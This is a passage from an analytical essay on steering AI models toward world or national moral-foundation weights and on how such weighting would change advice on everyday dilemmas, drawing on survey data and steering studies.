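Minorities and dissenters have more to lose. People who have left a strict religious community, for example, may turn to an AI because everyone around them agrees with the majority. Developers could partly address this by letting the weights decide only between options that respect basic rights. This would protect dissenters in the most serious cases, but someone other than the majority would have to list those rights, and a developer who did so would have given up the idea that the majority decides.

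The most serious objection is that a common view can be wrong. Large majorities have accepted slavery, and their size did not justify it. Defenders of a world reference can answer that it is a fair procedure for people who disagree, not a way to discover moral truth, and that the views of a few employees in California may be wrong too. This is a good reply to a developer who simply prefers personal views, but a weaker one to a developer who can give reasons, because people can examine reasons and an average doesn't come with any. If some purity judgments rest on beliefs about what happens to souls, averaging the judgments will not show whether the beliefs are true.

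Dao-Sy and colleagues likewise write that although their method makes a model better at matching what a population said, this doesn't show that a majority preference should govern a decision. On balance, a world average is a reasonable starting point for rules that people in many countries must share, but a poor one for personal advice.

### Following the user's own country

A developer could instead use the average of the country where the user lives. This would avoid some of the worst mismatches, such as giving an Egyptian and a Japanese user the same purity weight. But the benefit would be modest, because people within a country differ so much. Country accounts for about 30% of the variation in purity scores, so an estimate of a person's score based on the national average would typically be about 16% closer than one based on a single average for everyone. For care, where country accounts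 for 14%, the improvement would be about 7%.

Models also have to represent accurately what people in each country think. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which naming a culture in the prompt reduced bias for 71–81% of 107 countries, but not for the rest.

Some people in every country also differ from its national average. A secular Egyptian might well get better advice from a model with world weights than from one with Egyptian weights. Dao-Sy and colleagues write that a system using their method must "never infer a person's values from their nationality" and should prefer values that users state themselves. In a conversation, the best option is to ask the user. The model should treat a national or world average only as a first guess and drop it as soon as the user says something more specific.

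### Instructions and personas

Steering means changing how a language model answers, by instructions, by training or by altering its internal activity. An instruction can state the weights directly or give the model a persona (a description of someone to answer as). Training requires suitable examples and a new run for each set of weights. Altering internal activity requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

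A persona can bring a model's answers closer to a country's average without mentioning any moral foundations or scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* told three models that they were an adult Norwegian, picked at random for a survey, who had grown up in a Nordic welfare state and had moderate moral views typical of Norway. The squared distance between each model's scores and the Norwegian average, adjusted for how much Norwegians vary on each foundation, fell by 44% for Gemma 4 E4B, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B.

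Squaring the distances makes the improvement look larger than it is. The unsquared distances fell by 25%, 38% and 52%. For comparison, the mean squared distance of individual Norwegians from their own average is about 5. Gemma's was 3.65 without a persona, so it was already closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is. With the persona, it fell to 2.05.

With the answer scale reversed, Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention check was about 30% without the persona and 98% with it. Some of its apparent moral change may therefore be a change in how well it read the questions.

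Stronger personas had much larger effects. One persona cared above all about suffering and fair treatment, and another was devoted to loyalty, tradition and order. The researchers added up the gaps between these two personas' scores on each group of foundations, for a maximum of 60 points. The totals were 32.6 for Gemma and 20 to 22 for the Qwen models. Instructions can therefore move these scores a long way, but it is difficult to move them by the right amount.

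### A panel of personas

Dao-Sy and colleagues tried to solve this problem by writing four personas for each country from World Values Survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one for the country as a whole. The model faces an accident dilemma as each persona in turn, and the program records how strongly the model prefers one option. The program then moves the model's answer toward the average of the four preferences.

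The more the personas disagree, the less the model should trust their average. Under simple assumptions, the best fraction of the full correction to apply is

d² ÷ (d² + v/n)

where d is the correction the model truly needs, v is the variance among the personas and n is their number. If d is 1, v is 4 and there are four personas, the model should apply half the correction. If the personas agree closely and v is 0.4, it should apply 91%. Nobody knows d in practice, so the method approximates this rule. It also pulls each new answer toward the average of its earlier answers for the same country.

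The researchers compared seven models with people in 20 countries on six preferences, such as sparing the young or the larger group. The distance between the models' preferences and people's fell by 10–24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346. When the researchers instead described the country's values to Phi-4 in a single prompt, it fell only to 0.452. Summarizing a national survey in the instructions may therefore achieve very little, even though the Norwegian persona worked well on a questionnaire.

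Much of the improvement doesn't depend on which country's profile the panel is given. In two Qwen2.5 models, the panel reduced the distance by 0.07 to 0.09. Giving it the wrong country's profile made the result worse by only 0.001 to 0.003 in the smaller model and about 0.02 in the larger one. On this measure, a model can move closer to every country at once by giving less extreme answers. Llama 3.3 70B improved by 21%, but its pattern across the six preferences was still unrelated to people's.

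The part of the method that responds to disagreement also contributed almost nothing. Most of the gain came from averaging the personas and from the running average for each country. In just over half of the dilemmas, at least one of the four personas ended up worse off by the method's own measure, even though the method counts losses more heavily than gains. A panel drawn from the whole world would disagree even more than four personas from one country.

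### Altering internal activity

Language models process text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. To alter these numbers, researchers record them for texts about a concept and for contrasting texts, subtract one set from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to a layer's output while the model answers.

The Norwegian study did this with a single pair of contrasting sentences, with poor results. Pushing the two Qwen3 models toward loyalty left all five foundation scores within 0.13 points of one another, on a scale from 6 to 36. Gemma's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but its authority score rose by 8.4 and its purity score by 5.9. Pushing Gemma toward betrayal should have lowered its loyalty score, but raised it by 1.0. It also brought Gemma closer to the Norwegians, reducing its squared distance from 5.42 to 1.87. Flatter scores happened to be nearer the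 Norwegian average, so steering shouldn't be judged by distance alone.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* got much better results with a more careful version, which used about 200 short scenarios per foundation instead of one pair of sentences and chose the best layer separately for each of 14 models. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the intended MFQ-2 score rose or fell in proportion to the push. For four of the models, the paper also tested pushing on the ten most relevant small features that another program had found in the activity. The effect was at least as strong in 17 of 20 cases.

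This is good evidence that developers can adjust each foundation by changing a model's internal activity. It doesn't show that they can change one foundation without changing the others, which the Norwegian attempt failed to do. Developers also need to calibrate the adjustment separately for each model, because chatbot training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to it but made Mistral 7B about twenty times more responsive.

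### Political side effects

Steering on morality also changes a model's politics. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, told 12 models, including GPT-5.2, to answer as someone who agreed with all the MFQ-1 items for one foundation, and then as someone who rejected them. Each time, the models took the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements give an economic position from left to right and a social position from libertarian to authoritarian. Both scales run from −10 to 10. These are the average shifts from rejecting a foundation to endorsing it:

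| Foundation | Economic (+ is right) | Social (+ is authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

Authority shifted the models' scores by about a third of the social scale. The shift grew to 9.28 when the models had to choose the answer most likely to win over a voter with those moral views.

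Adopting world weights would shift the model much less than the experiment did, because the experiment compared complete agreement with complete rejection. If the effect is proportional, raising authority by 0.3 points on the MFQ-2's 1-to-5 scale would move the model about half a point toward authoritarian positions. Raising care at the same time would partly offset this.

Some of the shift is to be expected, since a person who cares more about obedience will usually support stricter rules. But the connection may also be stronger in the models than in people. In the survey of 19 countries, purity predicted right-wing views only weakly after accounting for the other foundations. Yuan and colleagues compared the models with people only for utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, so we can't tell from their study whether the shifts for the five foundations are realistic.

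### Do steered scores carry over to real answers?

For the most part, nobody knows whether changing a model's questionnaire answers also changes the advice it gives. The Norwegian study tested only the questionnaire. The study of internal activity found matching changes on a second questionnaire about values and on a question about political ideology, and Yuan and colleagues measured answers to a political test. These results show that the changes reach beyond the original items, but not how the model would respond to a user who asks for help with a family quarrel. Jung and colleagues found that, in models without steering, scores on moral questionnaires did not predict the advice the models gave.

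Dao-Sy and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use. Their panel raised accuracy on judgments about everyday social norms by 2.2 and 2.4 percentage points in two models, from a little over 50%. They also had models write short passages without naming a country, and used the panel to choose between drafts. In one model, mentions of things typical of the intended country rose from 8 to 47 across 288 prompts. But a passage can mention local food and still give advice that local people would reject. On two other tests, naming the country or averaging the personas worked better than the full method.

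An older experiment, reported in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), did test a decision. It instructed models to prioritize one foundation and then asked them to donate money. Models told to prioritize avoiding harm gave 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty. The instruction affected the decision, but most people would have expected the models that prioritized avoiding harm to give more.

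## How such an AI would answer everyday questions

An AI that weighed the foundations as most of the world does would probably give the same verdict as current assistants on most everyday questions. It would differ more in what it brought up, such as a parent's wishes or a religious rule. Its verdict would change in some close cases, sometimes for the worse.

Nobody appears to have tested a model with such weights on requests for advice, so all the answers in this table, including the typical assistant's, are reasoned illustrations. "World weights" are the scores of the 19 countries that Atari and colleagues surveyed, weighted by population.

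| Question | Main foundations | Typical answer today | Likely change with world weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I take a job abroad or stay near my ageing mother? | Care, loyalty, proportionality | Weigh your needs and hers; the choice is yours | Treats staying as a possible duty and asks what she expects |
| Should we live together before we marry? | Purity, authority, care | Yes, if you both want to | Mentions religion and both families; sometimes advises waiting |
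| Should I report my cousin for cheating at work? | Loyalty, proportionality, authority | Usually yes | Suggests talking to the cousin first; still reports serious fraud |
| Is it all right to swear among friends? | Purity, loyalty | Yes, if nobody minds | Same verdict, but asks who else can hear |
| Should I take a natural remedy or a chemically identical drug? | Purity, care | Either; compare price and dose | Ideally none |
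| May I contradict an elder in public? | Authority, care | Yes, politely | Prefers a private word unless someone could be hurt |

A single foundation weight can hide large differences between items. Atari's team published the average answers of Americans, Indians and Iranians to a draft of the MFQ-2, on the usual scale from 1 to 5. These draft items are the closest to the six questions:

| Question | Closest draft item | United States | India | Iran |
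|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | Remaining loyal to one's family | 3.21 | 4.11 | 3.86 |
| Living together | Admiring people who stay virgins until marriage | 2.44 | 3.77 | 2.55 |
| Cousin | Staying loyal to family members who do wrong | 2.32 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Swearing | Being upset by casual foul language | 2.20 | 3.58 | 3.70 |
| Remedy | Using natural medicines, not identical man-made ones | 2.46 | 3.76 | 2.02 |
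| Elder | Learning from our elders | 3.56 | 4.03 | 2.94 |

The Iranians objected to swearing slightly more than the Indians did, but cared less about natural medicines than the Americans. Both are purity items, so a single purity weight for Iran would be too low for the question about swearing or too high for the one about the remedy. The Iranians also scored below the Americans on learning from elders. The Iranian sample was small and recruited through social media, so it may not be typical of the country.

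The final questionnaire does not include the two family items. Its loyalty items cover country, community and team, so applying the loyalty weight to a mother or a cousin is an extrapolation. Read literally, those items would count against the job abroad because the user would be leaving the country, not because of the mother.

### Living together before marriage

Suppose a couple plan to marry in two years and ask whether to move in together now. One of them lives alone and is unhappy, so moving in would help (care +1). But it may violate purity or authority, depending on their religion and their parents.

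Under the scoring rule (weights times effects), waiting scores zero. If moving in is a minor violation of purity (−1), the raw scores give 4.01 − 2.51 = +1.50 with Irish weights, 3.97 − 3.33 = +0.64 with world weights and 4.38 − 4.19 = +0.19 with Egyptian weights. All three favour moving in. Here are the results for other descriptions of the case, first with raw scores as weights and then with relative scores plus 1:

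| Effects of moving in | Ireland, raw | World, raw | Egypt, raw | Ireland, relative | World, relative | Egypt, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care +1 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.4 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Care +1, purity −1 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Care +1, purity −2 | −1.0 | −2.7 | −4.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Care +1, purity −1, authority −1 | −2.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
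| Care +2, purity −1, authority −1 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

With raw scores, the three sets of weights lead to the same verdict in every row. All the raw weights are fairly large, so an option with more violations than benefits nearly always loses. Relative scores spread the weights out, and purity's weight becomes 0.18 in Ireland but 1.01 in Egypt. The verdicts then differ if moving in gravely violates purity, or if it is a minor violation and the parents have also forbidden it. In the first case, world weights produce a tie.

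In the last row, one partner's current home is unsafe. Even with Egyptian weights, the AI would then narrowly favour the couple moving in together against the parents' wishes.

A typical assistant probably treats the question as a practical one about rent and compatibility, as in the first row, where a higher purity weight would change nothing. To describe the case differently, a developer would need to know what people think of the act itself.

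### What people say about particular acts

The best recent evidence comes from a 2025 survey of more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports whether people considered nine acts morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The samples represent national populations, which makes them better than the online panels behind the MFQ-2 scores. The survey had no questions about sex before marriage or unmarried couples living together, and the closest were about contraception, pornography and divorce.

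This table gives the percentage of people who called each act unacceptable, for seven of the acts. The "by population" column averages the national figures, weighted by each country's population.

| Act | Median country | By population | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 77 | 78 | France, 53 | Indonesia and Turkey, 92 |
| Gambling | 49 | 66 | Canada, 27 | Indonesia, 89 |
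| Abortion | 32 | 60 | Sweden, 5 | Indonesia, 93 |
| Homosexuality | 28 | 52 | Germany and Sweden, 5 | Nigeria, 96 |
| Drinking alcohol | 24 | 52 | Australia and Sweden, 7 | Indonesia, 83 |
| Divorce | 12 | 41 | Sweden, 4 | India, 65 |
| Using contraceptives | 8 | 29 | Sweden, 1 | India, 48 |

Affairs are the only act that a majority condemns in every country. The majorities against alcohol and homosexuality are narrow and depend on India, which has about two-fifths of the 25 countries' combined population. If 70% of Indians had condemned drinking instead of 76%, there would be no majority against it. The survey also leaves out China, so it can't show what most of the world thinks about either one. Counting countries equally gives a very different result. In the median country, only about a quarter of adults condemn drinking.

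Opinion on some acts does not divide between Western and non-Western countries. Gambling is unacceptable to 71% of Italians and 78% of South Koreans, but to only 40% of Japanese people. Religion does not reliably predict opinion either. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 82% of Nigerian Muslims condemn drinking, compared with 42% of Nigerian Christians. In Kenya, the two groups hardly differ (58% and 56%). Among Muslims, 44% in Indonesia but only 17% in Turkey condemn divorce.

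Seven of the 25 countries are also among the 19 with MFQ-2 scores. Across those seven, the national purity score correlates at about 0.90 with condemnation of homosexuality and of contraception, 0.83 with condemnation of divorce and 0.68 with condemnation of drinking. Seven countries is a very small sample, but the scores seem to carry some information about concrete judgments. They also leave large differences unexplained. Argentina and Japan have nearly the same purity score (2.60 and 2.63), yet 54% of Argentines condemn pornography and 41% condemn drinking, compared with 20% and 9% of Japanese people. A model that relied on the purity weight alone would treat the two countries alike.

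The "not a moral issue" option matters for what an assistant brings up. In the United States, 55% say that drinking is not a moral issue and another 29% call it acceptable, so an assistant that suggests a wine for dinner without moral comment would suit most Americans. In Indonesia, only 10% say it is not a moral issue, so many users would take the same suggestion as a recommendation to do something wrong.

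Opinion can also change faster than developers might expect. In Kenya, the share of people who condemn divorce fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025. In India, the share rose from 53% to 65%, mostly because more women now condemn divorce. A model that used weights or case descriptions from 2013 would be badly wrong about Kenya today.

Where no survey exists, a developer might ask a language model to estimate local opinion. But *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) found that the estimates of 20 models correlated with survey answers at 0.82 in Western regions and only 0.61 elsewhere.

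### The cousin who cheats at work

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on how six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, handle disloyalty to someone close. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative. The frauds range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000 with fabricated slips.

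The models answered 432 versions of each of three questions: whether it is right to report the act, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would report it. They had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

On average, the models answered yes to reporting more than 90% of the time when asked what is right or what they would do, but only about half the time when asked to predict what people do. They were less likely to choose reporting when the relationship was closer, especially in the predictions, where their reasons also contained more words about loyalty. In one example, o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend's burglary was right, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

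The paper's term for this, "inconsistency", is too strong. A person can believe that most people would not report a brother and still advise reporting him. People who stay silent may also think they are doing wrong. An AI that followed the world's moral opinion would need information about what people consider right, which predictions of their behaviour don't provide.

The predictions may not be accurate either. Four annotators judged whether the witness *should* report the act in 80 of the cases, but their answers cannot confirm what people would do. The paper acknowledges that it has no human responses to test the predictions against.

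The experiment does show that these models gave loyalty much less weight in their own decisions than in their predictions about people. The paper notes that this may suit some cultures better than others, because duties that depend on a person's role and relationships matter more in parts of East and South Asia. The prompts were in English and named no country. All six models are older than the leading assistants of late 2026. Training also seems to matter, since one of four versions of the open model OLMo predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it judged right (58%).

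World weights might not make an AI much more protective of a cousin who commits fraud. Reporting a $20 fraud punishes a small cheat (proportionality +1) but betrays a relative (loyalty −2). If each value's weight is its relative score plus 1, the total is −0.5 with Ireland's weights, −1.0 with world weights and −1.3 with Egypt's, so all three weigh against reporting. For a $20,000 fraud, the effect on proportionality rises to +2, and reporting also upholds the employer's legitimate rules (authority +1). The totals are then +2.0, +1.5 and +0.9, so all three favor reporting.

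Even with Irish weights, the answer is not to report the small fraud. So if this description of the case is fair, a Western weighting of the foundations doesn't fully explain why the models favour reporting so often. Training for honesty, which Kirgis suspected of lowering models' loyalty ratings, may be part of the reason.

A yes-or-no question also leaves out talking to the cousin, which many people would do first. If the cousin can repay the money and stop, the user may be able to deal with the cheating without betraying a relative. The scoring rule compares only the options it is given, so an AI that took loyalty seriously would need to look for options like this one. The AI should still not help the user hide a serious fraud.

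### A job abroad and an ageing mother

If the mother is healthy but would like her son nearby, taking the job rewards his years of work (proportionality +1) and lets her down (loyalty −1). Taking the job scores +0.44 with Ireland's weights, +0.15 with world weights and −0.05 with Egypt's, so the weights make a slight difference in this almost evenly balanced case.

Her health matters much more. If she is frail and his absence would hurt her (care −1), the score falls to about −1.2 with all three sets of weights (again calculated as relative scores plus 1). If his new salary would pay for good care she cannot otherwise afford (care +1), all three favour the job. A typical assistant already asks about her health, money and other relatives who could help, and an AI with world weights should ask the same.

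The AI would differ in how it talks about the choice. An assistant that says "you shouldn't feel guilty about putting your own life first" has taken a position on what children owe their parents. A user who sees caring for a parent as a duty may find this reassurance irrelevant. An AI with world weights would be more likely to treat the guilt as a sign of an obligation the user accepts, and to discuss how he could meet it from abroad. It might suggest regular visits, a shared plan with his sister or a one-year contract.

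If the mother has only said that she would miss her son, her opinion counts under care or loyalty. If the family believes a son must obey her wish, it also counts under authority. Indians in the draft survey averaged 4.19 on the importance of obedience to parents, compared with 3.26 for Americans and 3.07 for Iranians.

### Elders and swearing

The weights give little support for the common expectation that a non-Western morality forbids contradicting an elder. Authority's weight, calculated as its relative score plus 1, is 1.16 in Ireland, 1.18 with world weights and 1.00 in Egypt. Care has a lower weight outside Ireland, so authority counts for somewhat more relative to care, but not enough to change many verdicts.

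If a grandfather at a wedding gets the date of a battle wrong, correcting him would embarrass him and help nobody, so an AI using any of the three sets of weights would let the mistake pass. If he tells a niece with diabetes that she can stop taking insulin, correcting him might save her life, so care (+2) outweighs authority (−1) under all three sets.

The more useful change would be in the advice about how to do it. The user could tell the niece to check with her doctor before changing anything, without saying the grandfather is wrong, and then speak to him alone. This protects her, and he loses little respect. A typical assistant might also recommend politeness, but may treat it as good manners rather than something the user owes him.

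Whether swearing is acceptable depends mainly on the audience. Among friends who all swear, it can show closeness (loyalty +1), even if it also slightly violates purity (−1). The result is positive with Ireland's weights (+0.8), the world's (+0.5) and Egypt's (+0.2). A person could agree with the MFQ-2 item on foul language because they are thinking of strangers shouting on a bus, and still not mind a friend's joke at home. If a friend's grandmother is in the next room, authority also matters, and the answer may change. So the AI needs to know who can hear, which is more useful here than a precise purity weight.

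### When a purity concern depends on a false belief

Vitamin C from a factory is the same molecule as vitamin C from an orange. Suppose a user asks whether to buy "natural" vitamin C tablets at twice the price of synthetic ones with the same dose and quality. If the natural tablets score higher on purity (+1) and the other scores are equal, an AI that gives purity any positive weight would recommend them. This is true even with Irish weights, so the rule can turn a mild preference into advice for everyone.

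The AI should first find out why the user prefers the natural tablets. If the user thinks they work better or are safer, that is a factual claim, and in this case it is false. The AI should say so however many people believe it. The high Indian score for natural medicines measures what people prefer, so it isn't evidence of how the tablets work.

Some users will accept the facts and still feel that a factory-made substance is unclean. That feeling is closer to what moral foundations theory means by purity. The preference costs a little money and harms nobody, so the AI can respect it without endorsing the false claim. If the harm account of purity is right, few users will feel this way.

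In practice, natural remedies are often not chemically identical to a drug. A plant extract may contain other active substances, and its dose may vary from one batch to the next. These differences fall under care, and they can count for or against the natural product. If someone wants to replace a necessary antibiotic with a herb that doesn't work, the danger (care −2) outweighs any gain in purity (+1) under all three sets of weights.

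### When a majority burdens a minority

The vitamin buyer bears the consequences of the preference, but a majority's preference can also burden other people. Suppose a gay man in Lagos asks whether his relationship is wrong. In Nigeria, 96% of adults say that homosexuality is morally unacceptable, so an AI that followed the national majority would tell him that his relationship is wrong. Across the 25 countries, weighted by population, 52% condemn homosexuality. An AI that followed that majority would give the same answer to a gay man in Berlin, where few of his neighbours would say so.

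Most people in these majorities lose nothing if the AI agrees with them, whereas he could lose a relationship that matters greatly to him. Counting everyone's opinion equally ignores this difference, and that is a strong reason not to let a majority decide the question for him.

Local opinion still matters to the advice, because an assistant that encouraged him to tell his family and colleagues could put him in danger. The AI can use the 96% as information about his risks without treating it as proof that he is doing wrong.

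The scoring rule causes a different problem when a woman asks whether to divorce a violent husband. Leaving protects her (care +2), but someone might also record that it breaks up the family (loyalty −1), defies her parents (authority −1) and violates a sacred vow (purity −1). With relative scores plus 1, the result is +1.1 for Ireland, −0.4 for world weights and −0.8 for Egypt, so the AI would advise her to stay under two of the three sets of weights. With raw scores, it would advise her to stay even under the Irish weights (−1.3).

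Nobody asked Egyptians about such a case, so this doesn't mean that most of them would tell her to stay. The rule may be counting one objection to divorce three times, under three foundations that are closely connected in most countries. It also gives escaping violence at most +2, however severe the violence. A developer could reduce the first problem by counting overlapping objections once, but would still need a separate rule that puts her safety first.

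Opinion surveys about divorce are also too general to settle her case. In Nigeria, 55% of adults called divorce unacceptable, but 13% said it depends on the situation, an answer the survey didn't offer. In Israel, 19% gave that answer. Some people who called divorce unacceptable would probably make an exception for violence if an interviewer mentioned it.

### Users who do not share the majority's view

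A model can take the majority's values into account by changing its verdict, by mentioning a concern it would otherwise leave out, or by asking whether the user has that concern. Changing the verdict is much riskier, because a wrong verdict may push users toward a choice they will regret, while an unnecessary mention or question usually wastes only a few seconds.

For example, a Nigerian woman might ask for help planning drinks for her wedding. If the AI followed the national majority, it would advise against alcohol, since 56% of Nigerians condemn drinking. But most Nigerian Christians do not. If she is Christian, the AI can suggest good non-alcoholic drinks for any Muslim guests without telling her that serving beer is wrong.

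The AI should also be careful about whether it gives religious or secular reasons. In the same survey, 99% of Indonesians and 85% of Indians said that a person must believe in God to be moral, compared with 31% of Americans and 10% of Swedes. A purely secular explanation may therefore seem incomplete to a religious user, but a religious one may alienate a secular user, even in Jakarta. If the user has already given a religious or secular reason, the AI can respond to that instead of guessing from the country.

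Asking users about their background can also annoy them or put them at risk. A user who wants to know whether to swear in a joke does not want to be questioned about religion. In some families and countries, a truthful answer about faith or sexuality could be dangerous if someone else read the conversation. The AI should ask only when the answer could change its advice, and should make it easy not to reply.

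For the couple who want to live together, the AI would usually need to ask only one question: "Would either of you, or anyone whose opinion matters to you, think this was wrong?" If the answer is no, the first row of the table applies and the AI can move on to rent and housework. If one partner thinks it would be a serious sin, the couple can't use a national average to decide how much that should count, and they need to discuss it before they sign a lease.
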